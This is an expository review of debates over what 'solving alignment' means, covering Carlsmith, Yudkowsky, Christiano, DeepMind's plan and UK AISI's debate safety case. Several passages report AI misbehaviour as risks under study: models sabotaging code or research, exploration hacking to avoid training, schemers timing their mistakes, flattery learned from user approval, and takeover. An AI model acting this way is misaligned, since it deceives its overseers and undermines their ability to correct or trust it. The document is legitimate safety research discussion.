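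Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest cases they only have to see whether a number, such as a model's benchmark score, goes up. In ordinary science they have to interpret experiments, but they can test each interpretation with more experiments, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue.

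He considers much alignment research to be ordinary science and is fairly optimistic about automating it. He is more worried about automating conceptual work, such as theories of agency and the original proposals for amplification and debate. Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so if an AI is supposed to match the top experts, someone has to decide who they are. Unclear success criteria are therefore a practical problem, because a company can't easily train an AI to do good conceptual research if its own staff can't agree on what good research looks like.

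Carlsmith's solution is to automate the experimental research first and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on debate and similar techniques, and on ways of detecting an AI that is secretly working against its developers. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can get this far without major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. But he also lists many ways to fail, including AIs that sabotage the research, too few examples of good work to train on, and too little time. He therefore thinks the ability to slow AI development down remains extremely important.

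One critic thought Carlsmith underestimated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The critic had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both. The critic attributed the discrepancy to a mistaken assumption about what one of the experiments measured. Carlsmith replied that if an AI suggested this explanation, people could probably test it. The critic answered that people can check an AI's claim that a paper is missing something, but can't check its claim that the paper is complete.

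Another reader was mildly concerned about an unintentional "shell game" over which alignment problems people must solve before building the automated researcher and which they can leave to it. Carlsmith said most of his analysis would stay the same if readers assumed the most demanding version, an AI ready to take over the research completely.

In 2026 Leike was still aiming for an automated researcher that his team could trust. Lack of trust was at least part of the obstacle, since frontier models still sabotaged code in tests that Lynch and colleagues ran that summer.

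### One attempt or many

Much of the disagreement about stopgaps depends on what people expect to happen after a failure. Suppose Gus and Hana both want a 95% chance of getting safely through five generations of AI. Gus thinks that any failure of alignment will be fatal. If the generations are independent, each has to be safe with probability

0.95^(1/5) ≈ 0.99

so he rejects any method that works less than 99% of the time. Hana thinks people will notice and repair 19 out of 20 failures. If a method fails with probability f, the chance of a fatal failure in each generation is only 0.05f, so she needs

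(1 − 0.05f)⁵ ≥ 0.95

which allows f to be as high as about 20%. For Hana, a method that works 80% of the time is enough.

| | Gus | Hana |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of safety they want over five generations | 95% | 95% |
| Share of failures they think are fatal | 100% | 5% |
| How often a method has to work | 99% | 80% |
| Chance of safety with a method that works 90% of the time | 59% | 97.5% |

Gus will call a method that works 90% of the time hopeless, and Hana will call it more than good enough. They want exactly the same thing, even though their standards will seem very different. Hana's calculation also depends on failures being separate events that people can learn from. If Soares is right about a sharp left turn, most of the risk comes from a single failure that earlier repairs won't have prepared people for.

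The same pattern appeared in the discussion of "AGI Ruin". One participant thought it much safer to deploy AI in small steps, with each model helping to supervise the next. Someone asked what careful developers were supposed to achieve before a less careful company destroyed the world six months later. The first participant suggested alignment research, new regulators and monitoring systems. Others doubted that the steps would be small. Their example was a neural network trained on multiplication, which might memorize one answer after another and then suddenly learn the general method. People who had only supervised the memorizing would be unprepared.

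### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano's position changed in the direction this argument implies. In 2019 he estimated, very roughly, that misalignment would reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, and in 2021 he still thought there was a good chance of getting by on improvised methods. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 and, Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*, began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

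He also gave probabilities for several different outcomes. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, companies would have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes his longer-run view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

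These figures can't be compared directly with the 10% from 2019, which included only misalignment and covered the entire future. But they very likely reflect a large increase in concern.

His goal had changed much less. As Patel describes it, Christiano still wants an AI that does what people ask in the way they mean it, which is close to intent alignment. He also still hopes AIs will work out much of the solution. He expects better grading of AI work and fixes for reward hacking to help with the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

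Christiano now doubts that there will be enough time for stopgaps to lead to something better. In 2022 he was forecasting how much delay companies would accept, but in 2026 he asked them to stop making their algorithms more capable until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. He had just joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

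### Would a shared standard have helped?

The exchange between Soares and Karnofsky comes closest to a controlled test of whether clear criteria settle a dispute. They agreed on what would make an AI dangerous and discussed the same hypothetical training process, but still reached very different conclusions. They disagreed about the facts, specifically what a neural network learns when it imitates a person. Clear criteria didn't resolve this disagreement but helped both men see exactly where it lay.

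The disagreement between Christiano and Irving looks more like one about goals. Christiano would have had less reason to look for something new in 2018 if he had only wanted amplification to work in practice, and Irving would have had more reason to worry if he had used the worst-case standard. But the only account of Irving's position here is Christiano's, and he said the difference in standards was only part of the explanation.

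If Christiano and Alfour both used Alfour's narrower definition of alignment work, or both used Christiano's broader one, most of the gap between their investment forecasts might disappear. They would still disagree about the danger, because Alfour would expect the larger system around the AI to go wrong and Christiano would expect future AIs to cope.

Leike and Wentworth would disagree whichever of their two standards they used. Leike's standard is an AI that speeds up alignment research, but Wentworth doubts that people could tell whether it was doing so. Wentworth's standard is real progress on aligning AI much smarter than people, which Leike thinks his minimal system would eventually provide. They disagree about how well people can recognize good alignment research that they couldn't have produced themselves. Researchers could study this now by testing whether people notice known flaws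 in a piece of work, though only for questions that somebody has already answered.

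## Stating the target: what explicit definitions settled

Some researchers tried to prevent arguments like these by stating exactly what they were aiming for. If unclear goals were the main cause of a dispute, critics should then have dropped any objections that applied only to some other goal, and either agreed or argued about whether the stated goal was good enough.

### The quarrel over the word "alignment"

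In a postscript to *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano says that he originally called his subject the control problem, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did, and changed the name after some people expressed concern about it. He sees a slight difference between the two terms. Locking an AI with bad goals in a very secure box would be a form of control, whereas alignment means building an AI whose goals don't conflict with its operator's.

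MIRI used "alignment" more broadly. On the website Arbital, Yudkowsky defined it as the topic of how to develop advanced AI "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Christiano objected that this would count nearly all AI work as alignment, including work that only makes AI more capable, because most people who work on AI think their work leads to good outcomes. The definition would even cover making an AI better at politics so that it doesn't accidentally start a war. He added that people who use the word this broadly can't complain when others stretch it further.

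They also argued about which meaning came first. Christiano thought his own usage predated the Arbital page, and conceded when he learned that the page was older. He still denied that "alignment" had clearly started out broad. MIRI's 2014 agenda had used the word for systems that pursue beneficial goals, and he recalled someone suggesting it to him as a name for the conflict of interest between developers and the AI they build. According to another participant, MIRI and Stuart Russell introduced the term together because the older name, "Friendly AI", made the whole problem sound like giving AI good values. MIRI and Russell turned out to mean different things by it. In a comment that *Don't call it AI alignment* reproduces, Rob Bensinger still preferred "alignment" for the technical side of getting good outcomes from AI, but regretted its overlap with Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's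 "intent alignment".

Christiano's narrower definition left open which mistakes an AI could make and still count as aligned. One critic described an AI that usually works out what its user wants, but doesn't realize that the user objects to mistreating conscious beings simulated on a computer. Under Christiano's definition, this AI seems to be aligned but mistaken, like the assistant who buys apples. The critic thought some mistakes must be too bad for anyone to say the AI was still trying to do what the user wants, but couldn't tell which ones. Christiano also accepted that an AI could be aligned without being corrigible. For example, an AI that effectively pursued his long-term values might temporarily take power from him so that it could expand faster.

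The dispute over the word "alignment" mostly ended in a compromise. On AXRP in 2021, Christiano used the word and immediately specified that he meant intent alignment. Others began using "outcome alignment" for MIRI's meaning. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes replacing the word with "aimability", for getting AI to do what its creators or users intend, and "goalcraft", for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. These terms make it easier to tell what someone means, but they didn't bring Christiano and MIRI closer to agreeing on how hard either problem is.

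### Six problems with one name

At the AI Objectives Institute, Grietzer listed six problems that people call "the alignment problem":

1. Preventing a takeover by AI agents that develop goals of their own
2. Making an AI's reasoning understandable to people
3. Making AI good at the tasks people give it
4. Making sure that AI strengthens people's ability to act for themselves rather than eroding it
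5. Getting advanced AI agents to learn a human utility function
6. Making sure that AI has good long-term effects on society

Grietzer thinks that people who talk about a single alignment problem assume, often without saying so, that one of these is the key to the rest. His example is an argument between mainstream AI researchers, who count more reliable performance on tasks as progress in alignment, and people worried about takeover, who call the same work capabilities research labeled as safety. To get past this, he says, both sides need to state how they think more reliable AI affects the risk of takeover. They would then be arguing about a factual question, for which people could at least look for evidence.

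David Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026) explains how "alignment" also came to mean making AI good at tasks. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, didn't follow instructions. It could translate "apple" into French, but only if someone gave it the start of a list of translated fruits to continue. Techniques from alignment research turned models like this into products anyone could use, and many AI researchers then began using "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what people want. Krueger says this is different from getting it to want what people want, since a model can also fail because it doesn't know how to do something.

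Some people did adjust their positions once they noticed this difference. In the discussion of *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, one participant first argued that alignment just means preventing existential risk. He then retreated to the claim that some of what OpenAI calls alignment, such as making GPT better at following instructions, isn't alignment, and pointed out that he was moving his own goalposts.

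The ambiguity can also affect the law. Jha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent and calls for suitable ways to evaluate models, but doesn't distinguish between kinds of alignment. An auditor might therefore test a model for demographic bias when the worry is that it could copy itself to other computers, or the other way round.

### The bar in "AGI Ruin"

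Yudkowsky stated a numerical target in the preamble to "AGI Ruin" (2022). He would accept a powerful AI that carries out a pivotal engineering task beyond human ability and has less than a 50% chance of killing more than one billion people. He explicitly does not ask for provable alignment, an exact match with human values, good arguments about moral dilemmas, or certainty that the AI won't kill everyone. He also denies that the problem is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

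Yudkowsky also states the bar as "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". This isn't quite the same as the 50% test, because an AI that was certain to kill half of humanity would leave survivors but fail that test. He treats the two as nearly equivalent because he thinks almost all the difficulty lies in making an AI less than certain to kill everyone. He says anyone who managed that could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort.

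In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, Soares adopts the same bar and compares it to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. Such a circuit is usually easy to improve. If its errors are independent, for instance, the majority answer from about 13,500 runs will be right 99% of the time. But nobody can run a possibly lethal AI thousands of times and take a vote, so Soares must mean that people who understood AI well enough to reach 50% would already have solved most of the problem. This is plausible, but it's a belief about how hard the remaining work is, and the circuit comparison provides little evidence for it.

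The target is far more demanding about what the AI can do. Yudkowsky says that a sponge is perfectly safe, but that building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. His example of a pivotal task is burning all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this and uses it only as a slight overestimate of the power required. He also says that people must succeed within a time limit and on the first attempt that could kill everyone.

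Yudkowsky's bar is surprisingly low compared with those of more optimistic people. Shlegeris thought it unacceptable for companies to impose a 10–20% risk of takeover unilaterally, but a plan with that risk would easily meet the numerical part of Yudkowsky's bar. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic because he expects the available methods to fail even by this much more lenient standard, so the disagreement is about facts rather than how much safety to demand.

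Stating the bar did not end the misunderstanding. Soares wrote his essay because he kept having to make the point in conversation, and he described the belief that proofs had ever been a key part of MIRI's strategy as a common misconception. But critics who accepted the bar could no longer answer Yudkowsky by saying that perfect safety is impossible. They had to argue instead about how AI would develop, as those who expected gradual progress did.

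### Safety, benefits and three ways to succeed

Carlsmith's 2025 essay on what it means to solve the alignment problem starts from two goals, one of which is safety. He defines safety as avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs that have gone rogue become the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead. An AI has gone rogue if it seeks power in ways that neither its designer nor its user intended. The AIs don't have to cooperate, since humans became the dominant species without an agreed plan. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and it tries to do so, that is a disaster but not a loss of control, because the AI is doing what its users intended.

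The other goal is access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as help with curing diseases. People who could use AI to cure cancer but choose not to have still met this goal. Carlsmith cares most about the benefits for the transition to advanced AI, including safe help with designing the next generation of AI, or a warning that nobody can make that generation safe.

Carlsmith distinguishes three ways to achieve safety. People avoid the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents, which is how he described the world in early 2025. They handle it if they build such agents but can't safely use their main abilities, and perhaps only dare to use them for mathematics. They solve it if they build the agents, can safely use their main abilities and have access to the benefits. People might also get the benefits while avoiding the problem, for example by using many fast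 AIs that are only somewhat smarter than humans. Carlsmith would give up the benefits if safety required it, an outcome he calls "costly non-failure".

Carlsmith deliberately leaves out five stricter standards. One of them, safety at all scales, would require that people be able to proceed safely to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build. He thinks it makes little sense to plan for this now, because people could get help from the first superintelligent systems. If those systems tried their hardest and couldn't find a way, people wouldn't have found one either.

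Fully competitive safety also requires careful developers to be able to keep up with extremely reckless ones throughout. Carlsmith requires only that the burden of safety be small enough to prevent a loss of control under the competition that actually exists. He also expects most developers to have some reason for caution, since they too would lose control.

Permanent safety means that nobody ever loses control of AI again, and Carlsmith thinks seeking it means trying to control the future too much. Near-term safety covers only roughly the first few decades after superintelligence arrives. He also leaves near-term safety out of his definition, mainly to focus on the technical problem. He admits that someone could therefore solve alignment in his sense while another developer's rogue AI was already loose.

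Complete alignment requires an AI that fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection. This seems necessary to anyone who expects a superintelligence to pursue its long-term goals without limit and resist all correction, because a small error in those goals would then be catastrophic. Carlsmith doesn't accept this view and thinks people can probably limit an AI's options, give it rules such as not lying, and keep the ability to shut it down.

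### The agendas against the stricter standards

The aims from the earlier disputes require different combinations of these five standards.

| Aim | All scales | Fully competitive | Permanent | Near-term | Complete alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's pivotal act | No | No | Yes, by Christiano's account | Yes | No |
| Christiano's amplification | Yes | Nearly | No | No | No |
| Ambitious value learning | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
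| Narrow value learning | No | Not stated | No | No | No |
| Debate, with Barnes and Christiano's goal | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Christiano's worst-case search | Yes | Nearly | No | No | No |
| Leike's automated researcher | No | Not stated | No | No | No |

Christiano's aims cover all scales and come close to full competitiveness, but leave out permanent and near-term safety. MIRI's pivotal act does the reverse, so neither side has the stricter standard overall. Here, their disagreement about what counts as success is a difference in which standards they include.

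Only ambitious value learning requires complete alignment. MIRI once had a similar goal, but Yudkowsky had explicitly rejected it as a requirement by the time of "AGI Ruin". An objection to a perfect match with human values therefore does not apply to most of the aims in the table.

Leike's target, an automated researcher, is lower than Carlsmith's because it doesn't have to be superintelligent. Carlsmith considered a similar milestone and sees such AIs as a key source of hope, but he also wanted to examine the problems superintelligence would bring.

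Shallow Review, an online catalogue of safety research, labels agendas with a "target case". The target is the average case for data filtering, which removes harmful text before training, and the worst case for AI control, which tries to get useful work out of AIs that may be working against their developers. Readers can tell from these labels roughly how much confidence a method is meant to provide, but not how capable an AI it has to cover or for how long.

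### How readers answered Carlsmith

Carlsmith posted a rough version of his definition in 2024, and the replies are fairly good evidence of what stating a target does. Some objections disappeared quickly. One reader thought the definition would count alignment as unsolved if people missed out on AI's benefits because of misuse or poor coordination. Carlsmith answered by quoting his text, which required only access to the benefits.

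Another reader asked whether it would be a takeover if AIs with strange goals legally acquired most of the world's wealth and political power while humans continued to thrive. Carlsmith first answered yes, though he thought it might not be a bad one. He added that the question was pushing him towards counting only takeovers in which the AIs don't cooperate with people. In the 2025 version, he says that voluntary transfers of power are not losses of control.

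A harder objection was that Carlsmith would count alignment as solved even if people kept hostile AIs under intense and exploitative control. Carlsmith agreed that it sounds odd to call alignment solved when the AIs would kill their owners at the first good opportunity. He wondered whether to call his subject the existential risk from power-seeking AI instead, since that was what he really cared about. He and the critic may have agreed on the facts and disagreed only about what to call solving alignment.

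Most of the longer replies accepted that Carlsmith had described a coherent target but disputed whether it was enough. One critic argued that people can't stay in control of superintelligent AI for long, because once AI lets everyone increase their power in secret, the most vicious person eventually wins. He therefore thought the safest course was to hand the future to an AI better than people. Another said that even a superintelligence that only gives advice would really be in charge, since its advice could change people in ways they didn't foresee. Both wanted something closer to complete alignment because of a forecast that Carlsmith rejects.

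A curator at LessWrong, the forum where the 2024 version appeared, praised the distinction between avoiding, handling and solving the problem. But he realized only partway through that Carlsmith was discussing the lower end of superintelligence rather than the most intelligent AI possible. He thought this choice rested on "a bunch of empirical beliefs" about how AI will develop, and that Carlsmith hadn't stated most of them. The complaint is fair, because the lower target makes sense if people will have time to use the first superintelligent systems before much stronger ones arrive. Someone who expects AI to pass through that range in a few weeks will find the target far too modest, however clearly Carlsmith defines it.

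The definition may have changed at least one reader's research plans. They had been working towards safety at all scales or permanent safety, and said Carlsmith's warning against trying to solve the whole future might change their mind, but they couldn't tell from the essay what to research instead.

### Is "solving alignment" a category mistake?

Some critics reject the idea that alignment can be solved. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to raising children, staying married and keeping peace between countries, which people have to keep working at. It also discusses whom an AI should be aligned with. Individual users may want harmful things, shareholders want profit, majorities can oppress minorities, and developers are a small and unrepresentative group. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval, the model learned to flatter people, and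 many of them liked it. The remaining candidate is objective morality, but people who rely on an AI to discover it must already know that the AI is aligned.

One reader answered that a system generally good at managing a relationship or an alliance would be a solution, even if its work never ended. This reader thought such a system would also have to beat its competitors, and noted that many people therefore consider it unwise to aim for one.

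How much the objection matters depends on the target. It counts heavily against permanent safety and complete alignment, but Carlsmith rejects permanent safety for much the same reason, and his solution leaves people with plenty to do. Yudkowsky's bar is whether one AI can complete one task without being likely to kill a billion people. People can answer that yes or no without settling what marriage or morality requires. Christiano's definition refers to the operator, so it avoids the question of whom to align AI with but leaves open who the operator should be.

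### The scope of a company's plan

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states its scope early. It covers AI that matches or exceeds 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence to later work. It addresses misuse, when a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, and misalignment, when an AI knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend. It excludes honest mistakes by AI and harms from many people, organizations and AIs interacting. Under this scope, the plan doesn't aim at any of Carlsmith's five stricter standards.

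Google DeepMind made this choice partly because it thinks it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so it wants methods it can add to existing training at short notice. It recognizes that other approaches could give stronger theoretical guarantees, but it isn't clear they would be ready in time. It still recommends some investment in slower research, including agent foundations.

The plan also assumes that AI's general abilities won't jump suddenly when developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. If that holds, the company can test its methods on each generation of models and find mistaken assumptions in time, even if progress is very fast. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) calls the plan deliberately incremental because it aims to succeed with today's models and then check again at each new level of ability.

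Readers mostly responded to the plan on its own terms. In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, Mowshowitz argued that the plan's assumption about sudden jumps in AI development wasn't safe to make. Another reader was happy with the plan but thought the main obstacle was getting the company's leaders to accept moderately costly safety measures. Neither complained that the plan failed to solve alignment for every possible AI.

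Anthropic has set itself smaller targets with dates, and in 2026 it stated how confident it was of meeting them. For one goal, it had high confidence in most parts but only moderate confidence in those that use interpretability, which might take longer than the time available before a model is released. In October it reported that it had kept Claude's constitution public and up to date, and that it uses an automated assessment to check its models against the constitution.

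Outsiders can check whether a document is public much more easily than whether a model is aligned with it. Krueger calls the problem of verifying alignment the assurance problem, and complains that researchers who say their AI is "very aligned" often don't make clear whether they also claim to have solved it. He thinks it could be much harder than alignment itself, because developers shape an AI's goals by trial and error and can't inspect those goals directly. He also says nobody knows how aligned is aligned enough.

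## Safety cases: an argument about one system in one setting

Researchers with a precise target still need a way to show that a particular AI meets it, a problem Krueger calls assurance. Engineers in other industries address this problem with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given setting. If researchers from rival agendas had to fit their work into such an argument, they would at least have to say which claim their work supports.

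### From reactors to language models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Britain later required them from offshore oil and gas companies and from railway operators. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in one standard notation. Regulators who use safety cases set a goal and leave the company to argue that it has met that goal, so they don't have to prescribe every safety measure.

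Suppose a railway company wants to run driverless trains on one fenced line at up to 60 km/h. The top claim in its safety case might be that the trains will hit a person less than once in a hundred years. The company breaks this into smaller claims: sensors detect a person 200 metres away in any weather, the brakes stop a train within 150 metres, and staff keep the fence in repair. It has to support each one with evidence, such as test results or maintenance records, and explain why together they are enough to establish the top claim. A reviewer might object that nobody tested the sensors in fog. If the company later wants to run the trains at 100 km/h, it has to make a new case, because they would need nearly three times the distance to stop.

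Researchers began adapting the method to advanced AI in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the AI cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

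### The debate safety case

In May 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a sketch of a safety case for a model trained by debate. In its imagined setting, an AI company uses the model internally for AI research. One copy answers questions from staff but can't run code. Another copy works in an offline datacentre. Staff send it a question that would take people a week or two to answer. It works for perhaps 12 hours and returns a kind of research paper, and then staff reset the datacentre. The model isn't extremely superhuman, and nobody asks it questions that involve value judgements.

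The main argument covers only the copy in the datacentre. Its top claim is that this agent is honest enough not to cause unacceptable outcomes, where being honest means giving correct answers. Four claims support it:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A model that plays this well is wrong in at most a small fraction, ε, of cases.
3. The error rate stays below ε while the company uses the model.
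4. A model with this error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Developers can partly support claim 1 by continuing to train until the model stops improving. But a model can stop improving because it has never tried a better strategy. UK AISI worries most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a model might avoid using a counterargument it would rather people didn't know about. One possible test is to train one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward falls sharply, it probably hadn't been playing as well as it could. In 2025 nobody knew how to get robust evidence of this kind. UK AISI called its belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle "mostly a hunch" and left the box for evidence empty.

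Claim 2 is difficult because people can't check the model's answers directly, so the institute compares debate with an imaginary procedure in which judges examine every possible argument and counterargument. If each claim splits into ten and the argument goes ten levels deep, the judges would have to make ten billion judgements, whereas a debate follows a single path. Claim 2 holds if a debate gives nearly the same answer as the procedure, small differences don't matter, and the procedure finds the truth.

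Obfuscated arguments could stop debate from matching the full procedure. The institute relied on prover-estimator debate to deal with them, but that method was still unpublished and requires that honest arguments be stable. The institute had no evidence that they would be, so it left another box in the safety case empty.

Even the full procedure could give wrong answers. A dishonest debater might use a word in different senses in different branches of the argument, and judges who each see only the end of one branch wouldn't notice. Judges might also share a bias, and systematic errors won't cancel out during training as random ones should. Developers could test judges on mathematics, where they can check the answers, but people who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects well. A model that imitates people would also do most of the judging, so developers need evidence that it isn't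 deliberately misrepresenting them. UK AISI expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

To support claim 3, the company keeps training the model while using it. It subjects every answer and action to debate and regularly retrains the model on the results, so a model that had only pretended to be honest would face the same pressure as before. Retraining doesn't undo damage the model has already done, so the argument depends on how much damage a few mistakes can do.

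### Counting the mistakes

Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if a few decisions can cause only a little damage. To argue that the datacentre is low-stakes, UK AISI assumes that every mistake is the worst one possible, as if the model were a perfectly competent schemer. It then compares the number of mistakes the model can make with the number needed to cause a disaster, such as undetected sabotage of the research.

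Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in each run and 0.1% of them are mistakes, for an average of ten. Assuming the mistakes occur at random, the agent will make enough of them for sabotage in more than 99% of runs if sabotage takes three bad actions, but practically never if it takes 50. Staff reset the datacentre so that the agent can't continue a plan from one run to the next, since it would make about 50 mistakes over five runs.

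However, an average of ten mistakes per run could also mean 50 mistakes in a fifth of the runs and none in the rest. Resetting the datacentre wouldn't rule this out, because a model could decide at random when to misbehave. Claim 4 therefore needs a limit on the mistakes in each run as well as on the average. UK AISI recognizes the general problem in its research agenda. Standard learning theory treats errors as random, but a sufficiently advanced AI might choose where to make them.

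If a single mistake could be catastrophic, claim 4 is false and continued training no longer supports claim 3. The institute expected this to be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. It began with the easier case partly because early AI might do essential alignment research in a low-stakes setting before anyone builds those systems. This is close to Leike's plan, but it states the conditions that the plan depends on.

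### What an asymptotic guarantee promises

The theoretical part of the case is a proof that a system will meet some specification if the process that produces it has enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. UK AISI calls this an asymptotic guarantee. For example, researchers might prove that a model's error rate falls below 0.1% with enough training and sufficiently accurate judges. Someone still has to show that a particular company's training was enough, and the proof may not give the amount needed.

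The institute chose this kind of guarantee because experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence about later ones, while formally verifying an entire AI may be too hard. It would supplement the guarantee with tests of the model's behaviour and, where possible, evidence from inside the network. Researchers can therefore hold the training game to a mathematical standard and use experiments to test whether real training gets close enough to the ideal. This won't satisfy someone who demands a guarantee for the whole system, and the institute itself said in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong argument for alignment from its sketch.

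### Turning gaps into research problems

UK AISI plans to write sketches like this for promising alignment methods, look for gaps, and restate the gaps as problems in existing fields such as complexity theory. It then wants to fund experts in those fields who don't yet work on alignment. They can work on many of the problems in parallel, without first understanding the whole safety case.

A mathematician can make progress on systematic human error, for example, without taking a view on AI takeover. A theorist can assume that people answer some unknown 1% of questions wrongly, rather than that their errors are random. The problem is then to design a debate that detects whether changing 1% of the answers could reverse the conclusion, and reports uncertainty if so.

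Another problem is finding the situations in which a model would behave badly. Interpretability researchers could work on this without having to explain the entire neural network, while debate theorists assume a solution exists and work on the rest. The list of open problems also included obfuscated arguments, and theorists have since made progress on them.

One commenter on the agenda didn't expect debate to succeed but was glad it led to problems that would be useful to solve anyway. The commenter doubted, though, that researchers could formalize all of them in advance. Systematic human error, spelled out in enough detail, might include nearly everything people get wrong. A member of the team answered that an unknown set of errors is at least a weaker assumption than random errors, and added that writing the safety case sketch had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the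 problem than before.

### Where the other agendas fit

A safety case could be a common standard if people from different agendas could each identify the claim in it that their work supports. UK AISI names interpretability and learning theory as possible sources of evidence about exploration. Parts of the other agendas would be easy to include too.

| What the debate case needs | Research that could help |
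|---|---|
| Evidence that the model has tried the best strategies | Interpretability, learning theory |
| Evidence that many small arguments add up to the truth | Experiments on factored cognition (amplification) |
| A limit on judges' systematic errors | Models of how people make mistakes (reward learning) |
| Good estimates of claims too hard to check | Logical uncertainty (agent foundations) |
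| Evidence that copies of a model can't coordinate without communicating | Decision theory (agent foundations) |

A debater who estimates probabilities is much like a person wondering whether 8,051 is prime. A theory of logical uncertainty could help explain what makes such an estimate good, even if nobody ever runs logical induction on a real problem. That would meet Soares's looser standard for agent foundations. The imaginary procedure strongly resembles Christiano's very large team of people who each do a small task, so Yudkowsky's doubts about whether such a team can think well apply to one identifiable part of the debate case. Knowing which part they apply to doesn't resolve the doubts, but it shows that better protocols won't either.

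Other work has no clear place in this safety case. The case requires the AI to answer research questions correctly, so the AI doesn't need to have learned everything people value. MIRI's older hope of building an AI from a theory of rational agency would need its own safety case, about a system nobody has designed. Research that mainly makes people less confused is also hard to place until someone knows which claim it will clarify. This is a weakness of judging research by its contribution to a safety case, since researchers in 2014 could hardly have known that logical uncertainty might matter to debate. People who think debate is hopeless also have no reason to judge their own work by how much it helps debate.

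In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) gives a more general argument for agent foundations. He writes that anyone who applies established safety methods to highly capable AI immediately runs into scientific problems that the field studies. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If it is too narrow, they leave out risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for things the designer can't control. Christiano and Alfour's 2022 argument was partly about such a boundary. To write a safety case together, they would have had to decide whether to include the larger system around the model.

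Rival methods are easier to compare when they have the same top claim. The institute chose honesty partly because several agendas aim for roughly that, including debate and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a plan for an AI that makes predictions without goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) divides the argument for Scientist AI into labelled components and considers objections to each. One component is the claim that deceptive predictors are extremely rare among the possible ones, while the debate case depends on good exploration. A critic can judge which of these assumptions is more believable.

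UK AISI also proposes an experimental comparison. One team trains a model to have bad goals, and another team applies its alignment method without knowing how the first team did it. They then measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. The comparison is open to any agenda that produces a training method, but not to one that produces only a theory.

### Choosing an acceptable risk

Somebody still has to decide what the top claim should be. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as something that causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who should decide. In established industries, regulators, companies and users must also decide how much residual risk to accept, which is the risk left after the company has done what it can.

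British safety engineers aim to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". A company can stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think this rule also helps when the possible harm is human extinction, which otherwise seems to make even a negligible probability unacceptable. But people will disagree widely about what cost is grossly disproportionate to a slightly lower chance of extinction. Ana and Ben, who both expected a method to leave an 8% risk of catastrophe, could agree with every line of a safety case and still disagree about whether to use the AI.

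Confidence in the argument is hard to measure too. If each of the four claims in the debate case has an independent 95% chance of being true, all four are true with probability

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

For 99% confidence in the whole case, each claim would need a probability of about 99.75%. If a claim is false, the case no longer rules out a disaster, but a disaster won't necessarily follow.

Ryan Greenblatt works through a harder example in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. If all the evidence looked quite favourable, he could imagine lowering his probability that an AI is scheming to about 3%, and he gives this only about a 15% chance. To bring the existential risk down to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence that is 13 times as likely if the AI is safe as if it isn't, which would reduce the odds of danger from 3:97 to about 0.23:97.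 He thinks getting that evidence would be quite difficult.

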